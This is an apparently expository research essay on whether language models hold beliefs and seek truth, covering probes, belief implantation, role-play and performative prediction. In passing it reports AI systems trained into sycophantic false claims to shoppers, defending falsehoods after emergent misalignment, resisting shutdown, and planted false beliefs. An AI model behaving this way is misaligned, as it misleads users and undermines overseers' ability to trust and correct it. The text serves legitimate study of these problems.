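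The sturdier probe also flipped during role-play. In one conversation, the model's character described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. In another, it discussed its own consciousness. The researchers replayed both from scripts, and by the end the probe placed false answers to questions about the topic at the factual end of its scale. Its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

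When two copies of a model argued in a script about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed them. The role-play effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so it may be stronger in more capable models.

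Lampinen and colleagues attribute the flips to role-play, not to a change in what the model knows, and the argument between the two copies supports this explanation. But they tested only a few conversations. The correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is also less certain than the location of Tripoli, although a chatbot's claim to be a god is clearly false.

### Fifteen historical characters

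Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared several ways of giving a model a character. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false statements the character would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements the character would have rejected, on matched topics.

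The statements in both sets are false today, so a record of truth that does not depend on the character should represent them the same way. If the record does depend on the character, the falsehoods the character believes should move towards "true" and the ones the character rejects should stay where they are.

This design also tests for some of the confusions described above. A separate probe distinguished believed from rejected falsehoods with 95% accuracy, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The truth probe scored both kinds of falsehood far below statements that were true in both periods. Believed falsehoods presumably appear in many old books, so the truth probe is unlikely to have been measuring only how often people had asserted something.

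The lightest methods Sturgeon and colleagues used were a prompt describing the character and a list of up to 32 questions answered with facts from the character's life. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. The deepest method, Open Character Training, starts with a written account of the character's voice and worldview and trains the model to prefer replies that fit it over the model's usual replies. It then trains the model on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, the researchers used models in which training on bad medical advice had produced emergent misalignment.

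To compare probes across models, they rescaled the scores. If known false statements score F on average and known true ones score T, a statement with score s has the position

(s − F) / (T − F)

A position of 0 is typical of false statements, and a position of 1 is typical of true ones. For example, if F is −3 and T is 5, a statement that scores −1 has a position of 0.25.

They also ran two tests of behaviour in which the conversation already contained the false claim as the model's own statement. In the challenge test, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Another model judged whether the reply defended the claim or was consistent with it. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

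| Training | Probe shift | What the shift measures | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character's answers | 0.05 | Rise for believed falsehoods (no layer stated) | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | Rise for believed falsehoods minus rise for rejected ones, layer 30 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | Rise for falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, layer 56 | 56% | 82% |

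The model trained on a character's answers gave the character's identity 98% of the time, but it defended only 14.2% of the falsehoods the character believed, compared with 64.9% of statements that were true in both periods. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. Some of this could be faithful role-play, since the prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, but modesty would not explain why the model defended true statements so much more often than false ones.

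The probe also shows only a slight change. This training raised the believed falsehoods by 0.05 on the scale, to 0.43, which implies that they started at about 0.38. Statements true in both periods were at 0.86 after the training. Most of the falsehoods' distance from zero was therefore present before the model learned to play a character.

Open Character Training had a much greater effect on behaviour. The model defended 62.3% of believed falsehoods but only 13.5% of rejected ones, so it was not simply defending every falsehood. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The smaller Qwen 3 8B showed the same pattern more weakly, defending 41.6% of believed falsehoods.

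Emergent misalignment shifted the probe's scores most on claims about atrocities. Scores rose by 0.16 on conspiracy theories and by 0.01 on ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong capital city. Extra training does not seem to explain the difference between this model and the ones that played characters. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same settings to train one Llama model on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's speech and another on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. The Lovelace model's scores shifted by 0.17, and it defended 3.3% of the tested claims. The misaligned model's scores shifted by 0.44, and it defended 45.8%.

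### How far the figures can be compared

The three probe shifts in the table measure different things. The paper calls 0.124 a rise, like the other two, but its later results show that it is the difference between two rises. It also comes from layer 30, where probe readings are unreliable. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the original probe could not distinguish true from false statements in chat format at layers 24 to 30, but at layer 56 it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time.

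At layer 56, the shift for Open Character Training was 0.201, while the comparable figure for training on a character's answers was close to zero. For emergent misalignment, subtracting the small rise in ordinary factual errors leaves a shift of 0.27. The results for the two deeper kinds of training are therefore closer than they appear in the table, although the two were tested on different statements. Some of the falsehoods about atrocities are value judgements, such as praise for a dictator, rather than factual errors.

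The behavioural figures for emergent misalignment don't refer to atrocities alone. They cover 390 falsehoods in 13 categories, including the ordinary factual errors. The model defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, even where the probe had hardly moved. It must often have defended claims that its own activations still marked as false. So the 56% and 82% show that it had become much more willing to maintain a false claim, but not that its record of the facts had changed to match. (It wasn't uniformly stubborn either, since it defended only 35% of true statements.)

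Probe scores and behaviour were only weakly related in the models trained on a character's answers. The correlation between a statement's score and whether the model defended it was 0.21, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation. The models defended statements about 7% of the time when the score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. This analysis also used layer 30, so the true relationship might be stronger, or the score might partly reflect something other than truth.

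Training can also rotate the truth direction, so that a probe fitted to the original model no longer matches the new one. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. At layer 56, the similarity between old and new directions was 0.82 after training on a character's answers, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after Open Character Training. Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the 0.58 with 0.97 for character answers, but the 0.97 comes from layer 30, and the difference at layer 56 is smaller.

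To deal with rotation, they trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model, then checked the results with the original probe. For emergent misalignment, the original probe showed an even larger shift. For Open Character Training, it showed a smaller one, 0.04 instead of 0.201, but the shift rose to 0.39 when they kept the original direction and reset the 0 and 1 points for the trained model. The shift is probably real, though its size is much less certain. It was positive for all 15 characters when the points were reset, and it mostly remained when they removed the direction that separates believed from rejected falsehoods.

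### Facts implanted by documents

The behavioural tests came from an earlier study, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which examined what happens when researchers deliberately give a model a false fact. The study worked mainly with the same Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision about joining a new league. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

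They compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 candidates. The second was editing the network's weights directly, which worked poorly throughout. The third was training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, including news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They called the result "belief depth" and tested it in three ways: whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether the model kept to it when challenged, and whether a probe classified it as true. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, might have to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Both the prompted and the document-trained models usually applied the implanted fact in such tasks.

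Slocum and colleagues challenged both sets of models by telling them to answer from first principles, asking them to find errors in texts that assumed the false fact, and having another model argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the document-trained ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning didn't make the document-trained models give it up either. When a document-trained version of Qwen3-32B was tested, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

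False claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The model had evidently kept enough of the correct law to recognise the error.

Prompts and documents both made an ordinary truth probe classify most implanted falsehoods as true and the corresponding facts as false. But the prompted models abandoned the falsehoods when challenged, so a flipped probe reading doesn't show that a model has lost the fact or will keep asserting the falsehood.

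Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine truths. The probe identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed every false event set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected the other falsehoods by traces of that style rather than by the model's disbelief.

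*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine prompting with training on documents. It trained a model on documents whose facts also appeared in a marked part of the prompt, so that new facts placed there might work like facts learned in training. The effect was stronger than that of ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the facts when the user pushed back.

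### One record, many characters

Training on documents may affect a model more deeply than training on a character's answers because the network can learn to predict a character's false claims without changing the facts it stores. If Darwin says something false about light, for example, the network only has to learn how he talks. But no single speaker accounts for a falsehood that thousands of articles, textbooks and scripts all treat as true, so changing the stored fact becomes an easier way to lower the loss. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a key reason for the depth of the effect, which fits this explanation. The two kinds of training also differed in content. Sturgeon and colleagues asked every character the same 300 questions, including one about a smell that brings back memories, so the training can't have covered most of the claims they later tested.

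The studies' results on prompts seem to conflict. In Llama 3.3 70B, a prompt to play Darwin barely moved the truth readings towards his errors, but a prompt containing an argument for a false claim reversed the readings. The long conversations with Gemma also reversed them. The most likely reason is that the Darwin prompt only specifies who is speaking, while the other prompts and conversations contain the disputed claims or discuss their subject at length. Researchers could test this by having the model argue for the aether as Darwin over several turns before they take the reading.

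These prompts don't change the weights, so whatever the network stored about light or chakras is still there for the next conversation. In that sense, one record serves many characters, and general facts stay readable through most role-play. But while a character is committed to a falsehood, the activations in that conversation can mark it as true, so an observer who relies on a probe may get the character's answer when they most need the network's.

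Training can change a model's record of what is true, though rarely all of it. Documents used in training can almost completely replace the record of an obscure event, while the record of the law of gravity survives in some form. Emergent misalignment changed the readings for claims about atrocities and conspiracies but not for claims about capital cities. Among the methods that taught a model to play a historical character, only Open Character Training clearly moved the readings for the character's errors towards "true", and those readings still fell well short of the ones for ordinary facts.

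The model that gives the United States 38 states could be either kind of case. Its training covered only the names of birds, which suggests that it still stores the modern figure. But training on bad medical advice was also narrow, and it shifted readings about history. To test the bird-name model, researchers would need to retrain a probe on it, check the probe in chat format, and challenge the model's answer. If the probe still marked "50" as true and the model abandoned "38" when challenged, the modern figure would very probably have survived.

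## Whether tracking truth amounts to aiming at it

Suppose a probe shows that the model trained on archaic bird names still represents the modern figure of 50 states. The model then tracks the number of states, but it may not have a belief about that number. Many philosophers think a belief also has to aim at truth.

### What it means for a belief to aim at truth

The phrase "beliefs aim at truth" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who used it in 1973. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Aim of Belief* explains the idea by noting that believing snow is black is a mistake, while imagining it is not. A false belief is defective even if it makes the believer happier, and on this view, being defective when false is part of what makes something a belief.

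The idea that belief aims at truth would explain why people can't believe things at will. Someone offered a fortune to believe that snow is black could say or imagine that it is, but couldn't simply decide to believe it, because the money has no bearing on the colour of snow. The idea would also explain why "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true.

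Philosophers disagree about what "aim" means here. David Velleman took it fairly literally. He held that to believe something is to accept it with the aim of doing so only if it is true. The aim may belong to the person or to whatever part of her mind regulates what she accepts. Others compare a belief to a move in chess. Sliding a piece of wood across a board counts as a chess move only if the rules of chess apply to it, and they argue that a state likewise counts as a belief only if truth is the standard for judging it. A third group denies that belief has any special aim and identifies beliefs by their effects. On that view, a walker believes there is a river ahead if she is disposed to act as though there is one.

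### An argument that pretrained models have no beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) apply the standard of truth to language models in *Are Language Models Rational?* They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world.

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard of correctness for a state inside a trained model comes from what the model is supposed to do.
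3. A purely pretrained model is supposed to match the probabilities of the next token in its data, and nothing more.
4. Its states are therefore defective only if they make those probabilities worse, and not simply because they are false.
5. So none of its states are beliefs.

The argument applies even to a network that has built a detailed model of the world. If a false but simple picture of the solar system predicted the corpus better than the true one, a network that used the false picture would be performing its task well. For the same reason, Hofweber and colleagues see no reason to require a pretrained model to be consistent. People should have consistent beliefs because the world they learn from contains no contradictions, whereas a pretrained model learns from a corpus that contains many.

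They think that later training can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth can become part of the standard for those states. Connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, as might pretraining it on text chosen for being true. (They acknowledge that raters actually reward what they believe to be true, which may not be a close enough connection.)

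On one view, a network has beliefs only if its states have the function of tracking truth, and they get that function only if the training text is true by design rather than by chance. But two developers could use the same corpus, one because it was true and the other because it was cheap, and end up with identical weights. Only the first developer's network would then have beliefs, though both would behave identically. This notion of belief may capture something about a network's purpose, but it can't help anyone predict what the network will do.

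Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement S. Take the prompt "Is it the case that S?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, and do the same for the replies that disagree:

strength of belief in S = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If agreement has a probability of 0.30 and disagreement 0.10, with the rest going to evasions, the strength of the belief is 0.75. But for a base model that predicted its corpus perfectly, this number would just be the share of writers who agreed among those who either agreed or disagreed, so the measure makes sense only if the model has beliefs. The measure also fails for models that can lie.

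### Truth as a means to something else

Levinstein and Herrmann reject a related argument, which they find in work by Shanahan and by Emily Bender and colleagues, that a language model's internal workings can't be sensitive to truth because the model only predicts words. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about companies, because they help her make money. Similarly, a network trained only to predict text might distinguish truth from falsehood because this improves its predictions.

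They don't claim that prediction must produce accurate internal states. They cite evolutionary models in which an organism benefits from misjudging the payoffs of an encounter, and others in which it does better by not learning about its surroundings at all. Whether prediction produces accurate states therefore depends on the task and the data, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

Evolution also casts doubt on the second premise above. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people came to track the truth in at least some domains. If the process that shaped a state sets its standard of correctness, human beliefs should be judged by reproductive success rather than truth.

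A defender of the premise could reply that a part can have its own function while serving a larger one. Hearts evolved because they helped animals survive, but a heart's function is to pump blood, and one that doesn't pump is defective. Beliefs might likewise have the function of being true. But then a state that lowers a network's loss by recording what is true could have that function too. Hofweber and colleagues would need another difference between evolution and pretraining. It can't be that pretraining sometimes rewards false states, because evolution sometimes does too.

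### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Ordinary ways of finding out what somebody believes don't work well on a language model. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar if one statement is true or a dollar if another is, and see which bet she takes. A model can't collect the dollar, and it may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the network, and they propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like:

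- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about settled matters that the model should know from its training.
- Coherence: it gives a statement and its paraphrase the same value, and it respects logic when statements are negated or combined.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from the sizes of numbers to the locations of cities.
- Use: the model uses it in deciding what to output.

A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence is useful because researchers can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. No single requirement is enough, since a record of popular opinion could meet the first two. So far, probes have given mixed evidence on whether models meet all four.

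The forecaster among the Aristotelians would meet all four requirements. She has an accurate and coherent view of the solar system, and uses it to predict what the town's only astronomer will say. But her job doesn't require her to improve that view unless doing so would improve her forecasts. We can use the requirements to identify what a system takes to be true, but not to tell whether it tries to find out more.

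### The charge of indifference

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reach a harsher conclusion in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for the truth. A liar must pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a student who hasn't done the reading and says whatever sounds knowledgeable doesn't care whether it is true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false and that the speaker misrepresents what he is up to.

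Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They draw this distinction because some of Frankfurt's examples involve no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is to produce text that looks human. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth of its output, even when the output is true. They are more tentative about hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to seem like an ordinary conversation partner, but whether this amounts to an intention depends on disputed views about the mind.

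The argument that a system has no intentions proves very little. A thermometer has no intentions, yet its reading depends on the temperature and people can rely on it. Hicks and colleagues consider a similar objection about rocks, and reply that rocks don't produce text that looks like assertions. The other argument relies on inferring how a system works from what it is designed to do, which Levinstein and Herrmann reject. A system built to produce convincing text might do so by keeping track of what is true.

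The two sides also disagree about post-training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback makes models indifferent to truth, because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and "truth carries no gradient". Hofweber and colleagues think the same method can make truth part of a state's standard. Who is right about a given model depends on what its raters rewarded. *The Polite Liar*'s general claim is too strong, since human feedback has reduced some common misconceptions.

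### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure how much a model's claims depend on what it takes to be true. For each statement, let p be the probability the model gives to its being true when answering a multiple-choice question, and let y be 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

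where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1. If it asserts the likely pair and denies the unlikely pair, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on what he believes. If it asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other, r is 0 and the index is 1, the maximum. An honest mistake doesn't raise the index, because the claim still matches the belief.

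Liang and colleagues also tested how training for customer satisfaction affects a shopping assistant. The shopper wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 5G, and the researchers varied what the assistant's product information showed about that feature. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

| Product information | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
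|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the information and the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude from the model's multiple-choice answers that its claims had mostly stopped reflecting its internal representation of the products, which had not become much less accurate.

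This is good evidence that a reward can make a model more indifferent to truth, but it counts against the claim that all language models are indifferent by design, because the model's claims depended fairly strongly on the facts before this training. The model was also small, and it was rewarded for satisfying the customer immediately, which a seller can easily do by saying yes. A reward based on how the customer felt a month later might have had a different effect.

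### When most people are wrong

The investor example shows how truth can be useful to a system with another goal. To test whether truth's usefulness for prediction means that a good predictor seeks truth, we need a case where the best prediction and the best-supported answer differ.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from an Anthropic fellowship programme, illustrates the difference between honesty and truth-seeking with an imaginary chatbot, LatGPT, trained mostly on church texts. In 1543, a user asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. A dishonest version thinks he is probably right but tells the user he is wrong, because the user is a clergyman who would be angry. An honest version that doesn't seek truth concludes from the Pope's statements that Copernicus is wrong and says so. A truth-seeking version decides that astronomical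 observations are a better guide than the Pope, and replies that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts new observations. The post defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge what it absorbed in training.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only 5% of the texts that answer the question agree with Copernicus. A careful reader starts out giving his theory a 10% chance, then learns of observations that are 50 times as likely if he is right. The odds rise from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85%. But 85% would be a bad forecast of the corpus, with an average loss of 1.81 nats, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 5%. Pretraining would therefore push the output towards 5% even if the network had correctly worked out the 85%.

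If the prompt asks what most people say, the predictor and the truth-seeker should both answer "the Sun moves." Their answers differ only when the question is about the Earth itself.

So the premise that truth helps prediction can be true even if the conclusion is false. A network might use its 85% to predict the next page of Copernicus's book but not to predict a sermon. The investor does seek truth, but only about matters that affect her profit, and she can commission a report when she lacks information. During pretraining, a network can't request information, because its text arrives in an order it doesn't control. A deployed system with a search tool can gather evidence, but its skill at prediction doesn't by itself determine whether it does so to get closer to the truth.

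### What truth-seeking would look like

One sign of truth-seeking would be asking for missing evidence. For example, LatGPT might generate a question about whether anyone had looked for the yearly shift in the stars' positions that Copernicus's theory implies. But a model could also produce this question by imitating astronomers, so researchers would have to test how it responded to the answer. They could tell one copy that careful observers had found the shift, and another that careful observers had looked and not found it. A truth-seeking system should become more confident in the theory in the first case and less confident in the second, by amounts that depend on how good the instruments were.

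Another sign would be revising a view against the consensus in the training text. Asking a current model about Copernicus can't test this, because his view is now the consensus. A fair test needs evidence that appeared after the model's training and that contradicts most of its sources. It should also score how the model handles the evidence, not only whether its answer turns out to be right.

A model that aims at truth should also give a clergyman and an astronomer the same verdict, provided that neither offers new evidence. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports a failure to do this. The researchers gave models questions with two possible answers, one of them false but easier to justify. When the user supported the false answer without giving a reason, it affected the models' written reasoning as well as their replies. The models reasoned worse and were less likely to mention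 considerations against that answer. The researchers did not look inside the models, so the models may have processed the missing considerations without writing them down.

### Opinions that move in a predictable direction

If somebody knows that by tonight she will be more confident that a bill will pass, whatever she reads today, she should be more confident already. Bayesian statisticians call this the martingale property, which means that her opinion after considering the evidence should, on average, equal her opinion before. Individual opinions can still change a great deal, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the starting opinion.

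He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to test models without knowing the right answers. Let b be the opinion at the start of a step in a model's reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δb the change by the end of the step. They fit the line

Δb = M · b + c

across many questions. The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a Bayesian. If M is 0.1, an opinion that starts at 0.8 will on average rise by 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2, so the two move further apart.

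The study tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. GPT-4o rated the opinion expressed in each model's written reasoning. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 setups in which a model reasoned on its own, and statistically significant in 48 of those 51. The table averages the published scores over three system prompts.

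| Questions | All six models | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Contested opinions | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Paper decisions | 0.057 | 0.065 |

Of the six models, only DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It had the lowest score on contested opinions under every prompt, though not on paper decisions. He and colleagues did not study such models systematically, and one early example is weak evidence about current ones. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly changed the average score, although it helped somewhat with forecasts. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but those scores were noisier.

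Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings probably don't explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rated an opening opinion too high by chance, its next rating would tend to be lower, which would push the score down. But a writing habit might explain some of the effect. People often open an argument cautiously and end it firmly, and a model that copied this habit would appear to grow more confident even if its view had not changed.

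He et al. found that, across the forecasting set-ups, forecasts were less accurate when scores were further from zero. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always predicting 50%. They did not find a clear link for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are themselves unreliable.

A score of zero doesn't show that a model seeks truth. A model that never changes its beliefs scores exactly zero, because Δb is always zero, and one that changes them at random scores about zero. The measure detects a bias towards the starting opinion, so researchers need other tests to find out whether a model responds to evidence.

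### One ability or several

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* treats this bias as one of seven failures. The others are hiding conceptual confusion behind detail, avoiding offence at the expense of accuracy, repeating common wisdom, reasoning towards the user's opinion, giving inconsistent answers, and being too vague to be proved wrong. The researchers found promising measures for every failure except vagueness. They describe the work as preliminary, and some of the measures rely on weak standards. For example, they checked the consistency measure against users' ratings of chatbots, which reflect what people like as well as what is true.

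Improvement on one measure rarely carried over to another. Training a model on one measure left its performance on other measures unchanged or worse about half the time. Across system prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at judging papers.

Some methods worked on their own. One rewarded a model for mentioning more of the considerations that people had raised about a question, without penalising it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. This seemed to make the model better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at weighing them. Another rewarded accurate probabilities for real events and made forecasts more accurate. Using the first method and then the second worked poorly, even though they seem complementary.

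If models had a single aim at truth, training that strengthened it should have improved most of the measures together. The results fit better with a collection of separate habits that training can change independently. But poor measures would also give inconsistent results, so the case for separate habits depends on the quality of the measures.

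## How prediction and simulation lead to agency

A system that seeks the truth about something has to choose actions, such as running a search, based on what they are likely to reveal. That requires agency, which means having preferences about future states and choosing actions for their consequences. Pretraining rewards models only for predicting text, yet coding assistants built on these models look through a program's files for whatever a task requires. Some of that agency may come from the people in the training text, and some from what developers do after pretraining.

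### Agents inside a predictor

The orthogonality thesis, an older idea in AI safety, holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. In 2022 janus, who introduced the terms "simulator" and "simulacra", extended the idea to text predictors. The prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to its own.

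A network that continues the record of a chess game has to predict the moves of both players, who want opposite results. If 30% of beginners lose their queen in some position, the best forecast of a beginner's move gives that blunder a probability of 0.3, even if the network could have found the winning move. An agent that wanted to win would never play the blunder. Similarly, ambitious villains in novels usually overlook something, so a network that continues such a novel will probably give the villain's plan a flaw rather than help the villain succeed.

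The thesis is about what a predictor can simulate, rather than what it usually simulates. A model trained mostly on human writing assigns far more probability to agents with ordinary human goals than to agents with other goals, unless the prompt suggests a different kind of agent.

A simulated agent can affect the world once software carries out what it writes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper from Yoshua Bengio's group, describes how this works even with a base model. A program puts a goal into the prompt, has the model write what a person with that goal would do next, carries out that action, and adds new observations to the next prompt. The whole loop pursues the goal, although the model only predicts text and would serve the opposite goal equally well if somebody edited the prompt.

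### Why the predictor itself need not want accuracy

The network might still have one goal of its own, to predict well. janus argued that pretraining creates no incentive for this goal. The training text already exists, and after each prediction the procedure feeds in the document's actual next token, whatever the network predicted. No software samples from the predictions or acts on them, so the network can't lower its loss by making the text easier to predict.

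To see the size of the effect, suppose half the entries in a weather diary begin with "dry" and half with "wet". The word after "dry" is always the same, while eight different words are equally common after "wet". A model could make the diary easier to predict by favouring "dry". The table gives the model's average loss over both words, assuming it predicts the second word as well as possible.

| Probability given to "dry" | Loss on the recorded diary | Loss on a diary the model writes itself |
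|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.733 | 1.733 |
| 0.90 | 2.244 | 0.533 |
| 0.99 | 3.347 | 0.077 |

Pretraining uses only the middle column, so it pushes the model back to 0.50. Favouring "dry" would improve the model's score only if training evaluated the model on its own writing.

janus named three behaviours to expect from a network that did want accuracy. It would try to shape its inputs so that they became easier to predict, it would try to improve itself, and it would resist shutdown, because a network that isn't running predicts nothing. These are hard to test for, since a base model can also write lines for a character who resists shutdown. To count against janus, the behaviour would have to persist across characters and serve prediction. Bengio and colleagues cite recent experiments in which models resisted shutdown, but developers had already post-trained those models, so the results reveal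 little about what pretraining does.

The network does prepare for later tokens in one sense. Training adjusts the weights for all positions in a text together, so the network can compute something at one position that only helps it predict later tokens. It may even put less of its capacity into predicting the current token to do this, as Beth Barnes and her readers discuss in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. But this is different from giving a worse forecast than it could in order to steer the text, which would raise the loss and gain nothing.

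Barnes also describes how a goal could arise without any such reward. A very capable network might predict some documents better by treating their author as a language model that is trying to predict its training data. It would then be simulating an agent that wants accuracy. If this helped often enough, training could build that agent's way of reasoning into the network. She calls this speculative, and nobody knows whether the gain in prediction would be large enough. So janus's argument removes the most obvious reason to expect a predictor to have goals, but it doesn't prove that a predictor can't develop them.

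### Training on a model's own actions

The argument's premise does not hold under reinforcement learning, because the consequences of the model's outputs affect its weights. The model generates a response or a series of actions, and training makes them more probable if the result scores well. In the diary example, if developers rewarded the model for predicting its own entries, the right-hand column would apply and the model would learn to write "dry" every day.

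This kind of training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human text to imitate. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a human game. The goal a network acquires may also differ from the one its developers intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent rewarded in a video game only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

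The argument extends to chat assistants. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop an alternative to them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training models to please people teaches them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, and that sycophancy is one result. That is possible, but a model can also learn a rewarded behaviour as a fixed habit. The shopping assistant that learned to claim every phone had 5G might have learned only that "yes" scores well, without predicting how the customer would react. To show agency, researchers would have to change which answer pleases the customer and see whether the model adapts.

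### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A model's outputs also have consequences when people act on them. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call it performative prediction when a forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts.

For example, a service might publish the probability of a run on a bank, in which customers withdraw so much money that the bank fails. Customers ignore any forecast below 80%, and the chance of a run is then 50%. A forecast of 80% or more starts a panic, and the chance rises to 95%. If f(q) is the chance of a run after the service announces q, a forecast is self-fulfilling when

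q = f(q)

Only two values satisfy this, 0.50 and 0.95. Both are accurate once announced, but their expected log losses differ:

- At 0.50: −0.50 · ln 0.50 − 0.50 · ln 0.50 = 0.693
- At 0.95: −0.95 · ln 0.95 − 0.05 · ln 0.05 = 0.199

The higher forecast has a lower loss because it makes the event more predictable. But its average loss would rise to 1.524 on historical records from a time when no one published forecasts and runs happened half the time, so training on those fixed records would keep the forecaster at 0.50. Retraining on each year's new outcomes would leave the forecaster at whichever of the two values it started from.

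The danger comes from comparing forecasters by their results. If the service tries out several versions for a year and keeps the one with the lowest loss, it will keep a version that announces 95%, and so cause more bank runs. This can happen even if no version has the goal of causing a run or represents that its forecasts cause one. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, both forecasts are performatively stable, but only 95% is performatively optimal. The loss also doesn't depend on which way the forecast pushes events. An announcement of 5% that calmed customers and reduced the chance of a run to 5% would have the same loss of 0.199.

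*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises this problem for any system that only answers questions, because a pure predictor would in effect choose which of the accurate forecasts comes true. It cites Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) for one remedy, which is to ask for the probability assuming the answer does not influence the world. In the bank example, that probability is 50%.

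The remedy works less well for warnings. Suppose an epidemic has a 90% chance of spreading if the authorities do nothing and a 10% chance if they act, and they act whenever the published forecast is at least 50%. No forecast is self-fulfilling here. The predictor's answer under the assumption is 90%, which is a useful warning but an inaccurate forecast once published, because the authorities then act and the chance falls to 10%.

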